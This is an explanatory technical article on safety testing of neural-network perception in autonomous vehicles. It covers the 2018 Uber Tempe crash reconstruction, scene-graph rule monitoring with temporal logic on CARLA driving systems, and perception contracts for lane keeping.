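# Testing Learned Robot Perception in High-Risk Scenarios Against Safety Properties Stated in Terms of Meaning

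## What is being tested, and why is checking raw outputs not enough?

Many self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots use *learned perception*, in which a neural network trained on example data turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. A robot needs such a description to act safely around people. These networks handle tasks that engineers long struggled to program by hand, such as telling a pedestrian from a lamp post, but they also make mistakes that are hard to foresee. Safety testers want to know what the robot will do when the network is wrong, and they can't learn that from the network's outputs alone.

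Robots are usually designed as a chain of components. Sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) produce raw data many times a second. The perception network turns the data into a list of objects with classes and positions. A planner uses the list to choose a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into commands for the actuators, such as the brakes, steering, rotors or arm joints. Then the robot moves, its view changes, and the chain runs again. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018), a survey from the University of California, Berkeley, uses automatic emergency braking as an example. A network detects and classifies objects in camera images, a controller acts on the result, and the vehicle's motion changes what the camera sees in the next image.

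Some robots don't produce a list of objects between sensing and control. In *end-to-end control*, a single network maps sensor data to actuator commands, as in an experimental Nvidia self-driving system that the Berkeley survey cites. *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (Katz, 2023) studies a network that maps runway images to a steering angle for a taxiing aircraft. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) examines an intermediate design developed by the carmaker Audi, in which a network computes the car's next waypoint and orientation, which a conventional controller can then follow.

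### The usual scores

For each camera frame, a typical detector outputs boxes, each with a class ("car", "bicycle") and a confidence score. Other networks label every pixel, or output coordinates such as an aircraft's sideways distance from the runway's centreline. Developers compare these outputs with human labels on images held back from training. Accuracy is the share of outputs that match the labels, and recall is the share of real objects that the network found.

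A second kind of score measures stability under small pixel changes. Take an image *x* that the network *f* classifies correctly. Let δ be a change to its pixels, μ(δ) the size of that change and β the tester's limit on the size. The network is *locally robust* at *x* if *f*(*x* + δ) is still correct for every δ with μ(δ) < β. It is globally robust if this holds at every *x*. Researchers began studying this property after finding that changes too faint for a person to notice could alter a network's answer.

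Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, shows one such case, in which a slightly altered picture of a street sign is labelled "bird house". He asks whether the alteration can occur in the real environment, how to treat large pixel changes that leave the scene equivalent, and how the wrong label affects the system that contains the network. The second question is a problem for pixel scores. At dusk, nearly every pixel changes while the street stays the same, so a network can be robust within β and still fail. Seshia, Desai and colleagues propose measuring closeness between scenes instead, so that two nearly identical arrangements of cars, people and road should give similar outputs when rendered as images. Given a good renderer, this addresses the first two questions fairly well, but it leaves the third open.

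To illustrate the third question, suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing in its lane 18 metres ahead. Over one second, its camera takes ten frames, each containing ten labelled objects. Detector A misses a parked car 80 metres away in five of the frames. Detector B misses the pedestrian in the first five. Each detector finds 95 of the 100 objects, so their scores are identical. With A, the car brakes at once at 7 m/s² and stops after about 14 metres. With B, it continues at full speed for half a second, covering 7 of the 18 metres before braking, and hits the pedestrian at roughly 22 km/h.

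The score doesn't distinguish the two errors because it gives every object the same weight. Seshia's talk shows a similar pair of misclassifications by a real network, Inception-v3, in a simulated emergency-braking system. He marks one as of no concern and the other as a real hazard. Seshia, Jha and Dreossi (2020) also argue in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* that developers need not make a network robust to pixel changes that never cause the whole system to fail, which matters when computing power is limited.

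### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

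The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her until the crash. The software reported no sensor or system failure on the trip. But it kept changing how it classified her, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
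| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The changes of class did harm because the software discarded the object's *tracking history*, the places where the sensors had already found it, at each one. The software predicted an object's path from this history and from a goal that went with the class (a vehicle in a lane will usually follow the lane). An object labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as static. For almost four seconds, the prediction therefore switched between an object at rest and one travelling up the next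 lane, while the woman was actually walking across the road towards the car's lane. The label "pedestrian" might have helped, since the software could predict a crossing for someone it continually classified that way, but the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

The car still had room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 74 metres away. The software limited braking to 7 m/s², built up at no more than 5 m/s³, and within those limits the car could stop from 45 mph in a little over 40 metres. But her predicted path did not cross the car's until 1.2 seconds before impact, when some 22 metres remained. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. After that it planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car struck her at 39 mph. By then the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the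 software was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Perception alone does not explain the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Still, the crash shows how little the usual scores would have revealed about the perception software. A detection score would have counted the pedestrian as found. A classification score would have counted the wrong labels, but it would not have shown that switching between them caused a further problem. Under one steady label, even a wrong one, the software would at least have kept its record of her sideways movement.

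Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history when the class changes and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal, and it removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided her. This is decent evidence that Uber fixed the faults it knew about, but weak evidence about how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because the company reran a single situation it had already studied.

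### Properties, scenarios and oracles

That rerun had the same parts as any test in this field. One is a *scenario*, a description of a setting, its actors and what they do, specific enough to run once the tester has set its parameters. "A car approaches at 45 mph at night while a person pushing a bicycle crosses from the left, away from any crosswalk" is a scenario whose open parameters include walking speed and crossing angle. Volvo varied only those two when it simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have performed. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it tested the braking logic but not perception.

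A test also needs something to check. A *semantic property* is a requirement stated over objects, their attributes and their relations in the world, not over pixels or network outputs. For the emergency-braking example, Seshia and colleagues require the distance between the *ego* (the vehicle under test) and an obstacle to stay at or above two metres:

G₀,ₜ ( ‖x_ego − x_obs‖ ≥ 2 )

Here x_ego and x_obs are the two positions, and G₀,ₜ means "at every moment from 0 to *t*". The formula contains no class, box or confidence value. More complex properties, such as "stop before passing a stop sign", need a fuller description of the scene. This is often a *scene graph*, whose nodes are things and whose edges are relations such as "is in lane".

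The *oracle* is whatever decides whether a test passed. In a simulator, the oracle for the two-metre rule can be a few lines of code that read the true positions, but on a real road someone has to measure those positions first.

Tests can also be open-loop or closed-loop. An *open-loop* test replays fixed inputs, such as a recorded drive, and checks the outputs. In a *closed-loop* test, the robot's actions change what it senses next. If the ten frames in the street scene above came from a recording, replaying them would be an open-loop test. In a closed-loop version, if the car braked at the first frame, the sixth would show the pedestrian further away than the recording does.

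Katz makes the same distinction between properties, using two aircraft on a possible collision course. "If the intruder is above and both are in level flight, descend" is a rule about single outputs, so a tester can check it against a table of inputs. "The aircraft should not collide" is about the whole encounter. A single "climb" advisory in a run of "descend" advisories breaks the first rule but may well not cause a collision. Open-loop tests take little effort to run and repeat, and they are a sensible way to catch gross errors. They can't show whether the robot would have hit anything, because that depends on the planner, the brakes and what happens in the seconds that follow.

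### Testing and proof

People use the word "verify" for two activities that support different conclusions. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes *formal verification* as a process in which an analyst supplies a model of the system *S*, a model of its environment *E*, and a property Φ, and a program checks whether *S*, running in *E*, satisfies Φ. A positive result covers every case in the model, while a negative one usually comes with a counterexample, a run in which the property fails. The paper also uses "formal verification" for simulation methods that state the property formally and then make a best effort to find violations. These methods are a form of testing, which, according to the paper, can raise the level of assurance but doesn't prove correctness.

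One failed run refutes the property for the system as simulated, however many later runs pass, while a passing run shows only that the property held in that run. Testers can't establish the property for all inputs by running every one, because there are too many. Seshia and colleagues calculate that a single colour frame of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible values, a number with more than four million digits.

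A proof avoids the counting problem, but it depends on the environment model *E*. If *E* contains only pedestrians who use crosswalks, a proof that the car never hits a pedestrian does not cover the Tempe crash, where the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk. If *E* is broad enough to include every behaviour, the analysis reports violations caused by behaviour that no real road user would show. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry warn that these spurious violations can make the analysis useless.

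### "How do you specify 'a car'?"

Both activities need Φ, and nobody knows how to write it for a perception network. The obvious candidate is "whenever the image contains a car, the network reports a car". To make that precise, someone would have to define, as a condition on pixel values, which images contain a car. The definition would have to include a car under a tarpaulin and one that shows only a wing mirror behind a van, but exclude a photograph of a car on the side of a bus. As Seshia asks, "How do you specify 'a car'?" A hand-written detector would face the same difficulty. In practice, people use labelled images instead of a definition, but the labels give the right answer only for the images in the set.

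One response is to learn the missing definition. For the Audi network, *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* trains an additional component, attached near the output layers, to recognise whether an input has a given property, and uses it in place of a written condition. This makes some proofs possible, but they then depend on a second learned component, which can itself be wrong.

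The more common approach is to specify how the whole system should behave. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argue that engineers should do this, and that a formal specification of the perception component may be unnecessary. A required minimum distance from any object is easy to state and doesn't refer to the network, so it applies both to a car with a separate detector and to one that goes straight from image to steering. It would also have applied in Tempe without anyone having to decide whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian or a bicycle.

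The main drawback of this answer, which its proponents acknowledge, is that a rule about the whole car doesn't tell the perception team what their network must achieve. Seshia and colleagues note in the 2018 survey that they can use such a rule to guide the search for dangerous inputs, but that this guidance is not a specification of the network. *Perception contracts*, which bound the perception error that the rest of the system can tolerate, are one attempt to supply that specification.

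The other drawback is that the oracle still depends on the hard concept. "Any object" includes a plastic bag drifting across the lane, and a car that brakes hard for every bag endangers the traffic behind it. Uber added its one-second delay because of that kind of worry. A tester who wants the rule to cover people and cars but not bags has to tell them apart in every run. This is easy in a simulator, which places the objects and keeps their labels. For recordings from a real street, people or another perception system have to supply the labels.

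## How is a safety rule about a scene written so that a program can check it?

A program can check the two-metre rule for emergency braking from two positions alone. To check "stop before passing a stop sign", it must also know which signs apply to the car's lane, whether the car is moving, and the order of events. Neither a camera image nor a list of bounding boxes provides this information directly.

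Scene Graph Safety Monitoring (SGSM) is one method for checking such rules. Felipe Toledo, Trey Woodlief, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer of the University of Virginia introduced it in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (2023). Their program turns each sampled moment of a drive into a scene graph, runs yes-or-no queries on the graph, and uses the answers to update a small state machine derived from the rule.

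### The graph

Toledo (2025), in *SD4AS*, his doctoral dissertation, defines a scene graph as a set of nodes and a set of one-way edges, with three functions. *Kind* gives the type of a node (car, lane, stop sign), *rel* gives the relation on an edge, and *att* gives attributes, such as a car's speed or the colour of a traffic light. One node is always the ego, and another is the lane it occupies. If the ego is approaching a red light, the graph contains at least these two edges:

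- Ego → *isIn* → Ego Lane
- Traffic Light [red] → *controlsTrafficOf* → Ego Lane

Toledo chose graphs over several simpler descriptions of a scene. Flat boxes drawn on an image lack depth, so a program can't use them to check a rule stated in metres. Three-dimensional boxes supply distances, but not the colour of a traffic light or the lane it controls. An English sentence could include all of this, but it has no fixed form, and a word like "close" doesn't give a distance in metres. The graph has a fixed vocabulary, which makes it easy to query, but a rule can mention only the kinds of things and relations that someone chose to include.

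In the SGSM study, the graphs came from the simulator's records rather than from cameras, so the checker worked from an accurate scene. The program then added the ego vehicle's speed and its steering and throttle commands as attributes of the ego node. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) also uses scene graphs, but to find scenarios in recorded drives.

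### Yes-or-no queries

The next step produces *atomic propositions*, yes-or-no statements about one moment. SGSM's query language has three main operations:

- relSet(*S*, *r*) starts from a set of nodes *S*, follows every edge with the relation *r*, and returns the nodes at the other end.
- relSetR(*S*, *r*) does the same against the direction of the edges.
- filterByAttr(*S*, *m*, *f*) keeps the members of *S* whose attribute *m* passes the test *f*.

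The stop-sign rule uses two propositions, hasStop and isStopped. The group's code repository, less-lab-uva's *Scene Graph Safety Monitoring (SGSM)*, builds them like this, where |*S*| is the number of nodes in *S* and ε is a speed close to zero:

- egoLanes = relSet(Ego, isIn)
- stopSigns = filterByAttr(all nodes, kind, "is a stop sign")
- stopSignLanes = relSet(stopSigns, controlsTrafficOf)
- **hasStop**: |stopSignLanes ∩ egoLanes| > 0
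- **isStopped**: |filterByAttr(Ego, speed, "is below ε")| = 1

So hasStop is true when a stop sign controls at least one of the lanes the ego is in. A sign for a side road has an edge to the side road's lane, so it doesn't count, however large it appears in the camera image. And isStopped is true when the ego node passes a filter for very low speed.

### Order in time

A single graph can't show whether the car stopped *before* passing the sign. For that, SGSM combines the propositions in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences. It uses the version for finite runs, since every test drive ends. Besides the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), the language has four operators:

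| Formula | Meaning at a given frame |
|---|---|
| X *p* | *p* is true at the next frame |
| G *p* | *p* is true from this frame to the end of the run |
| F *p* | *p* is true at this frame or some later one |
| *p* U *q* | *q* is true now or later, and *p* is true at every frame before that |

The stop-sign rule then reads:

G((¬hasStop ∧ X hasStop) → X(hasStop U (isStopped ∨ G hasStop)))

The part before the arrow matches the last frame before a new stop sign begins to control the ego car's lane. The X after the arrow moves forward one frame, to when the sign first applies. From then on, hasStop must remain true until the car is stationary, which means the car must not pass the sign before stopping.

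The last piece, G hasStop, covers a run that ends while the car is still approaching the sign. Without it, U would require a stop that hadn't happened yet, and the checker would report a false violation. The outer G repeats the check at every frame. A drive that never meets a stop sign gets a *vacuous pass*, meaning that it satisfies the formula because the condition before the arrow never becomes true.

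### From formula to automaton

A checker could reread the whole recording after every frame, but there is a cheaper way. A program can convert any formula of this kind into a *deterministic finite automaton*, a fixed set of states with exactly one next state for each combination of answers. SGSM does this once, before the drive, with an existing tool called LTLf2DFA. The stop-sign rule needs only four states. Toledo numbers them, but descriptive names make the table easier to follow:

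| Current state | Sign, car moving | Sign, car standing | No sign, car moving | No sign, car standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing pending (start) | Nothing pending | Nothing pending | No sign | No sign |
| No sign | Stop pending | Nothing pending | No sign | No sign |
| Stop pending | Stop pending | Nothing pending | **Violated** | No sign |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

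When a car that obeys the rule is on the open road, the automaton is in "No sign". When a stop sign begins to control the car's lane while the car is still moving, the automaton switches to "Stop pending" and stays there as the car slows down. When the car halts at the line, the state becomes "Nothing pending", and it stays the same as the car pulls away with the sign still controlling its lane. Once the car is past the sign, the automaton returns to "No sign".

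Toledo also gives a failing run by TCP, one of the driving systems in the study. At 9.5 seconds no stop line controls the car's lane, and the state is "No sign". At 21 and 22 seconds a stop line controls the lane and the car is moving, so the state is "Stop pending". At 23 seconds the car has entered the junction without stopping, so hasStop and isStopped are both false, and the automaton moves to "Violated". The car is going at least 7 mph in all four frames that Toledo prints. The automaton has no transition out of "Violated" because good driving later in the run cannot undo the missed stop.

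### Fifteen monitors and three driving systems

The Virginia group wrote nine rules from the state's driving code this way. Three of the rules contain a limit on speed or time, and the group tried three values for each limit, which made 15 monitors in total. The group ran the monitors on InterFuser, TCP and LAV, the top three systems in June 2022 on the public leaderboard for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. All three are research prototypes that drive with neural networks. InterFuser and LAV use three cameras and lidar, while TCP uses a single camera.

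Each of the three systems drove ten routes through a simulated town in closed loop. The monitors ran twice a second, because building a graph took 288 milliseconds on average and checking all the rules took another 67. The 15 monitors recorded 188 violations over the 30 runs. The maximum was 450, because each monitor recorded only the first violation in a run.

| Rule | InterFuser | TCP | LAV |
|---|---|---|---|
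| Stay out of the opposing lane | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay on the road | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Don't steer right in the rightmost lane | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Don't exceed 5 / 10 / 15 m/s within 4 m of a vehicle ahead | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| No throttle when the gap shrinks to under 4 m | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Don't stop without a reason | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Don't straddle lanes for more than 5 / 10 / 15 s | 10 / 5 / 5 | 5 / 3 / 3 | 8 / 6 / 5 |
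| Leave a junction within 5 / 10 / 15 s | 10 / 5 / 5 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Stop before passing a stop sign | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| **Total** | **72** | **51** | **65** |

The group also reports that the systems violated 71% of the properties on average. This is higher than 188 out of 450 (42%) because a property counts as violated if the system broke it on at least one of the ten routes.

Some of these violations are plainly bad driving. InterFuser failed to follow a right-hand bend and drifted into the opposing lane. LAV turned left too sharply and drove onto the median. The systems, which were the best entries on a leaderboard, ran a stop sign in 22 of the 30 runs.

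Counting only the first violation in each run also understates the amount of bad driving. In *The SGSM framework*, Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues extended the method by letting the monitors reset after a violation, so that they could measure how often and for how long a system broke a rule. Across 30 runs, they counted almost 1,400 violations, the longest of which lasted 9.25 minutes.

Other entries in the table depend more on how the group wrote the rule than on how the car drove. The clearest case is the ban on steering right, which was violated in every run. Its proposition is true whenever the steering command is greater than zero, and the formula makes an exception only for junctions. A car therefore breaks the rule by following a gentle right-hand bend or correcting a slight drift to the left. A careful human driver would very probably have failed all ten routes too. These 30 violations,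 about a sixth of the total, are weak evidence against any of the three systems.

The following-distance rule has the opposite problem. It applies only within four metres, a distance a car covers in about a quarter of a second at 15 m/s. A car could follow five metres behind a lorry at that speed without violating the rule. The row of zeros therefore doesn't establish that the cars kept a sufficient distance, although Toledo interprets it that way.

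The group looked at each of the 17 reported violations of the rule against needless stopping and found that only nine were unjustifiable. The other eight were reasonable driving, which became clear only when a person looked at the runs. In four of them, the car had stopped behind a stationary vehicle that was more than seven metres ahead, so the rule treated the lane as clear. In the other four, a traffic light was just changing from red.

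### What a time limit does to the result

SGSM checks durations by counting frames. At two frames a second, "not for more than five seconds" becomes, in effect, "never for ten frames in a row". The group tried limits of 5, 10 and 15 seconds for straddling lanes because lane changes take 4.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3, and the longest in the data they cite took 13.3 seconds. For junctions, they estimated that a left turn across a four-lane road at 10 mph takes five seconds, then allowed up to three times as long.

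The choice of time limit still matters a great deal. With five seconds to leave a junction, TCP fails on eight routes out of ten, and with ten seconds it fails on none. LAV fails on ten routes at five seconds, six at ten seconds and one at 15 seconds. InterFuser fails on ten at five seconds and on five at both longer limits. Toledo suggests that some of the systems may cross junctions cautiously. If so, the five-second monitor counts as a failure the kind of driving that many passengers would welcome.

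The limits also affect how the systems compare. TCP has 51 violations in total and LAV has 65, but these totals count a rule with three limits three times. If each rule counts once, at its most lenient limit, TCP and LAV tie at 35 violations and InterFuser has 42. The totals are therefore a poor basis for choosing between TCP and LAV.

### The formula and the law

Even a carefully written formula can differ from the law it represents. Toledo describes the stop-sign formula as necessary but not sufficient for obeying the law. A car can satisfy the formula by stopping well before the line, as soon as the sign starts to control its lane, and then rolling through the junction. If a second stop sign follows along the same lane, one stop can satisfy the formula for both.

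The automaton can also miss a violation. If it is in "Stop pending" and the car has passed the sign but is standing still at that frame, it moves to "No sign" instead of "Violated". A car that overshoots the line and halts within the half-second between two frames therefore passes. The slow sampling can also cause a legal stop to be flagged as a violation, because a very brief stop can fall between two frames and never make isStopped true.

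The distance rules are difficult for a different reason, because the law gives no exact requirement to translate. Section 46.2-816 of the Virginia code forbids following another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent", given the speed of both vehicles, the traffic and the state of the road. The group's thresholds of four and seven metres come from an earlier scene-graph generator for cars, which had relations called "near collision" and "super near". Engineers could do better by requiring a longer gap at higher speeds, and longer still in rain, but they would still have to pick the numbers, and a court could disagree with their choice.

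I would not want a tester to conclude from this that formal rules are useless.

Because the threshold is written down, anyone can at least see that it is seven metres, object to it, change it and rerun the check on the same recordings.

### How much of a driving code fits?

According to the abstract of Toledo's dissertation, the method captures 76% of the rules in the Virginia driving code. The full count is more modest. The relevant chapter of the code has 207 numbered sections. The group set aside 93 that concern administration or don't apply to typical autonomous vehicles, such as a ban on driving for more than 13 hours in 24. That left 114:

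| Can SGSM express the section? | Sections | Share of the 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 87 | 76% |
| Partly (some clauses only) | 8 | 7% |
| No, because it requires tracking a particular vehicle or object | 15 | 13% |
| No, because the wording is too vague | 4 | 4% |

The 76% figure is cautious because it does not count partly expressible sections as expressible. It also excludes the 93 inapplicable sections from the total. As a share of all 207 sections, the figure would be 42%.

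The bigger caveat is that "express" means only that the researchers judged that someone could write a suitable formula, and the dissertation prints formulas for only nine rules. Toledo describes these nine as a selection from the expressible rules, but six come from sections that his own table rates as only partly expressible (804, 821 and 833) or not expressible at all (816). The stop-sign rule is one of the six because its section, 821, also deals with giving way. The 76% is a reasonable estimate of how much the language can express, but it isn't a count of laws that a program can now check.

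*Formal methods to comply with rules* (2023) reviews research that uses temporal logic for everything from collision avoidance to complex rules of the road. *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025), a later paper from the Virginia group, notes that other groups have encoded parts of German and American rules, and Chinese traffic laws in full. However, the Chinese version relies on an outside source to set its variable for "another vehicle has priority", so it doesn't specify how a program would work out who has priority.

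### Keeping track of the same vehicle

Priority is hard for SGSM because each query ends in a plain yes or no. Suppose "following too closely" means being too close for two frames in a row:

G ¬(tooClose ∧ X tooClose)

In one frame, the ego is close behind a van. It changes lanes to overtake, and in the next frame it is close behind a car. tooClose is true in both frames, so the monitor reports a violation, although the ego hasn't followed either vehicle for two frames. The graph recorded which vehicle was close, but the query returned only "true".

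*Scene Flow Specifications* solves this with *symbolic entities*, variables that stand for the same thing throughout a run. The rule becomes "for every vehicle *e*, tooCloseTo(*e*) is never true in two consecutive frames." The program makes a separate copy of the automaton for each vehicle that *e* could be. tooCloseTo(*e*) is true and then false in the van's copy, and false and then true in the car's. Neither copy reaches a violation, which is correct.

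The same device can also express rules about giving way. In one formula from the paper, if one vehicle is already at a junction when another arrives at a stop sign there, the later vehicle must not fully enter until the earlier one has left. By the paper's count, symbolic entities raise the number of expressible sections from 87 to 110 out of 114, or 96%. The remaining four are catch-all provisions such as the ban on reckless driving.

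When the group repeated the earlier experiment with the new rules, the three systems failed 34 times in 30 runs to give way to a vehicle that had arrived first. TCP accounted for 16 of these failures, LAV for 14 and InterFuser for 4. InterFuser had the most violations under the original rules, so the choice of rules can change which system looks worst. The leaderboard didn't score this kind of giving way, and the developers had not designed their systems for it.

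Thresholds and definitions cause trouble here too. No system broke the rule on passing bicycles when the required gap was two metres between centres, so the group raised it to seven metres to show that the monitor could detect violations, and it then found two. In one of CARLA's recorded scenarios, the monitor reported three cases of a vehicle going out of turn. Each time, the vehicle had stopped several metres behind the line, so the formula didn't count it as having arrived and it had no place in the queue. SGSM's stop-sign rule would have accepted the same stop.

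Rules can also conflict. In another recorded scenario, the ego vehicle reaches a junction first and correctly lets an ambulance through, but the monitor for arrival order flags the ambulance for not waiting. The paper mentions *rulebooks*, which rank rules by priority, as a possible remedy, but leaves them for future work.

The method also needs more computation. For one rule with three symbolic entities, checking every possible combination across the group's recordings would have required so many automata that the number has about 28,000 digits. The program cut this to around 100 million by considering only entities of the right type and by not choosing a specific vehicle until the choice affected the result. When the rules ran in parallel and only the ego vehicle was checked, 99.63% of frames took less than half a second, not counting the time to build the graph. The slowest frame took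 more than 13 seconds. Frames with many road users take longest, and they are often the frames where a monitor is most needed.

The program also has to recognise the same vehicle from frame to frame. The simulator supplies this information, but a real car needs object tracking. Uber's software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's history whenever it reclassified her, and a monitor that relied on similar tracking could lose a pedestrian in the same way.

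### Drawing the rule instead

A formula full of nested operators is hard to read, and a traffic lawyer is unlikely to spot an error in one. Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025) criticize both Virginia methods for this in *Abstract Scene Graphs*. They argue that a textual query language requires special knowledge, makes mistakes more likely and makes it harder to discuss a rule with others involved in the project.

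They instead draw the rule as a graph. An *abstract scene graph* is a pattern of things and relations with limits on their attributes, such as an obstacle that has a speed of zero and is at most 20 metres from the ego vehicle. For longer manoeuvres, they draw one pattern per phase. Passing an obstacle by using the oncoming lane takes five patterns. In the lane-changing phase, for example, the ego vehicle must stay at least 5 metres from the obstacle and 30 metres from oncoming traffic.

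To check a scene, a program searches the scene's graph for a part with the same shape as the pattern, then tests the attributes. The search is computationally hard (subgraph isomorphism is NP-complete), and Saxena and colleagues accept that this limits its use in a moving car. They call the work a research preview and have not yet reported results from a driving system.

Their algorithm also returns "false" both when the scene matches the pattern but breaks one of the limits and when the scene doesn't match at all. The paper treats every "false" as a violation, so a car on an empty road would violate the rule about obstacles. SGSM avoids this with the arrow in its formulas, which applies a requirement only when its condition is true. A drawn rule needs an equivalent and a way to check that the phases happen in the right order before it can replace a formula like the one for stop signs.

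## What must perception get right for the robot to be safe?

In the Virginia experiments, the monitors recorded which rule a car broke, but not which part of the car caused the violation. A car with separate components can run a stop sign because the network missed the sign, because the planner did not act on a sign the network had detected, or because the brakes came on too late. Retraining the network helps only in the first case.

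### Rerunning the scenario with perfect perception

A tester with a simulator can separate these causes with an *attribution test*. The tester reruns the failed scenario from the same starting point, but gives the planner the true classes and positions instead of the network's output. If the car now obeys the rule, the violation depended on perception errors. If it breaks the rule again, the rest of the system can fail even when the planner receives correct inputs, although the network may have made mistakes too.

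Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, made this comparison for a simulated electric vehicle that keeps to its lane using a camera. They drove it twice from each of 50 random starting points, 0.6 to 0.9 metres from the centre of the lane, for three seconds each time, once with the network's estimates and once with the true values. The two versions differed systematically in how well the car followed the lane, and the network's estimates explain the difference because nothing else changed. They did this to check a simplified model of the network rather than to explain a violation, but the procedure is the same.

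Even if the result shows that a violation depends on perception errors, the better fix may be elsewhere in the system, as in Tempe, where the system discarded tracking history.

A simulator's true values can also include objects hidden from the sensors, so a planner that receives them will brake for a child behind a parked van whom no camera could have seen. Unless hidden objects are removed, the tester will mistake the sensors' limits for errors by the network. If the traffic or sensor noise is random, the tester also has to repeat both versions many times, since a violation can disappear by chance.

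The test also requires that the tester be able to replace the perception output with the true values, and end-to-end control has no list of objects to replace. The tester can instead render the same scene in better light and see whether the violation disappears, but this only makes the perception task easier and doesn't supply the true values.

### Errors that a controller can absorb

A perception team would rather know in advance which errors the rest of the system can tolerate than use an attribution test to explain each failure afterwards. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) specifies the tolerable errors with a *perception contract*, a condition on pairs of true and estimated values. If a pair meets the condition, the controller can safely act on the estimate.

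They use the same electric vehicle as an example. LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, estimates the car's distance *d* from the centre line and the angle ψ between its heading and the lane. A short formula turns these into a steering angle. The lane is four metres wide, so the safety rule is |*d*| ≤ 2. This rule concerns a single point on the car, so a wheel can cross the edge of the lane without violating the rule.

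The safety argument uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and after every step. Here the invariant is that *V* = √(*d*² + ψ²) never increases, with *d* in metres and ψ in radians. A car that starts within 1.2 metres of the centre and 15 degrees of the lane's direction has a *V* of at most 1.23. If the invariant holds, *d* can't exceed 1.23 metres, and the car stays in its lane.

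With perfect perception, the controller provably preserves this kind of invariant. An estimate is acceptable if the controller still preserves it when acting on the estimate. Two cases, worked out from the published formulas for a car parallel to the lane at 2.8 m/s, show what this allows over a step of 0.05 seconds:

- The car is 1 metre left of centre, but LaneNet places it 0.2 metres left. The controller steers right, more gently than it should, and the car ends the step about 4 millimetres closer to the centre. An error of 0.8 metres is acceptable here.
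- The car is 0.1 metres left of centre, but LaneNet places it 0.1 metres right. The controller steers left, and the car ends about 2 millimetres further out. An error of 0.2 metres breaks the invariant.

A single limit on the size of the error would therefore be wrong in both places. The second error is also harmless in practice, since a car 10 centimetres off centre is in no danger. Astorga and colleagues relax the invariant to allow for this:

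*V*(next) ≤ max(*V*(now), ρ)

With ρ = 1, *V* may grow while it is at most 1. It still can't exceed 1.23 from the starting positions above, so the safety argument holds.

The contract, written PC, only has to ensure that if PC(true, estimate) holds and the system satisfies the invariant, the system still satisfies the invariant after the controller acts on the estimate. Since the invariant holds at the start, by induction it holds after every step as long as the network meets the contract.

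The proof assumes that the mathematical model of the car covers everything the real car can do, and that the network meets the contract in every state the car reaches. Nobody can prove the second assumption, because nobody can define which images belong to a given position. Testers can only check it on images for which they know the true position. This is still progress, because they can now test the network by itself against a condition that comes from the safety of the whole car.

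### How large the tolerable errors are

Hsieh and colleagues had earlier described the tolerable errors with a simpler shape. They divided the car's positions and headings into a grid of 40, 80 or 160 cells. In each cell, they fitted a line to LaneNet's outputs to find its typical estimate, including any systematic bias. An optimiser then found the largest radius *r* for which every estimate *z* in this ball preserves the invariant:

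‖*z* − (*A z*\* + *b*)‖ ≤ *r*

Here *z*\* is the true value, and *A* and *b* come from the fitted line. The radius depends on what the controller can tolerate, not on how accurate the network is. The group counted how many of the network's outputs fell inside the ball. In several cells of the finest grid, the share was over 90%. Each cell had at least 300 test images, enough to say with 90% confidence that the true share was at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one.

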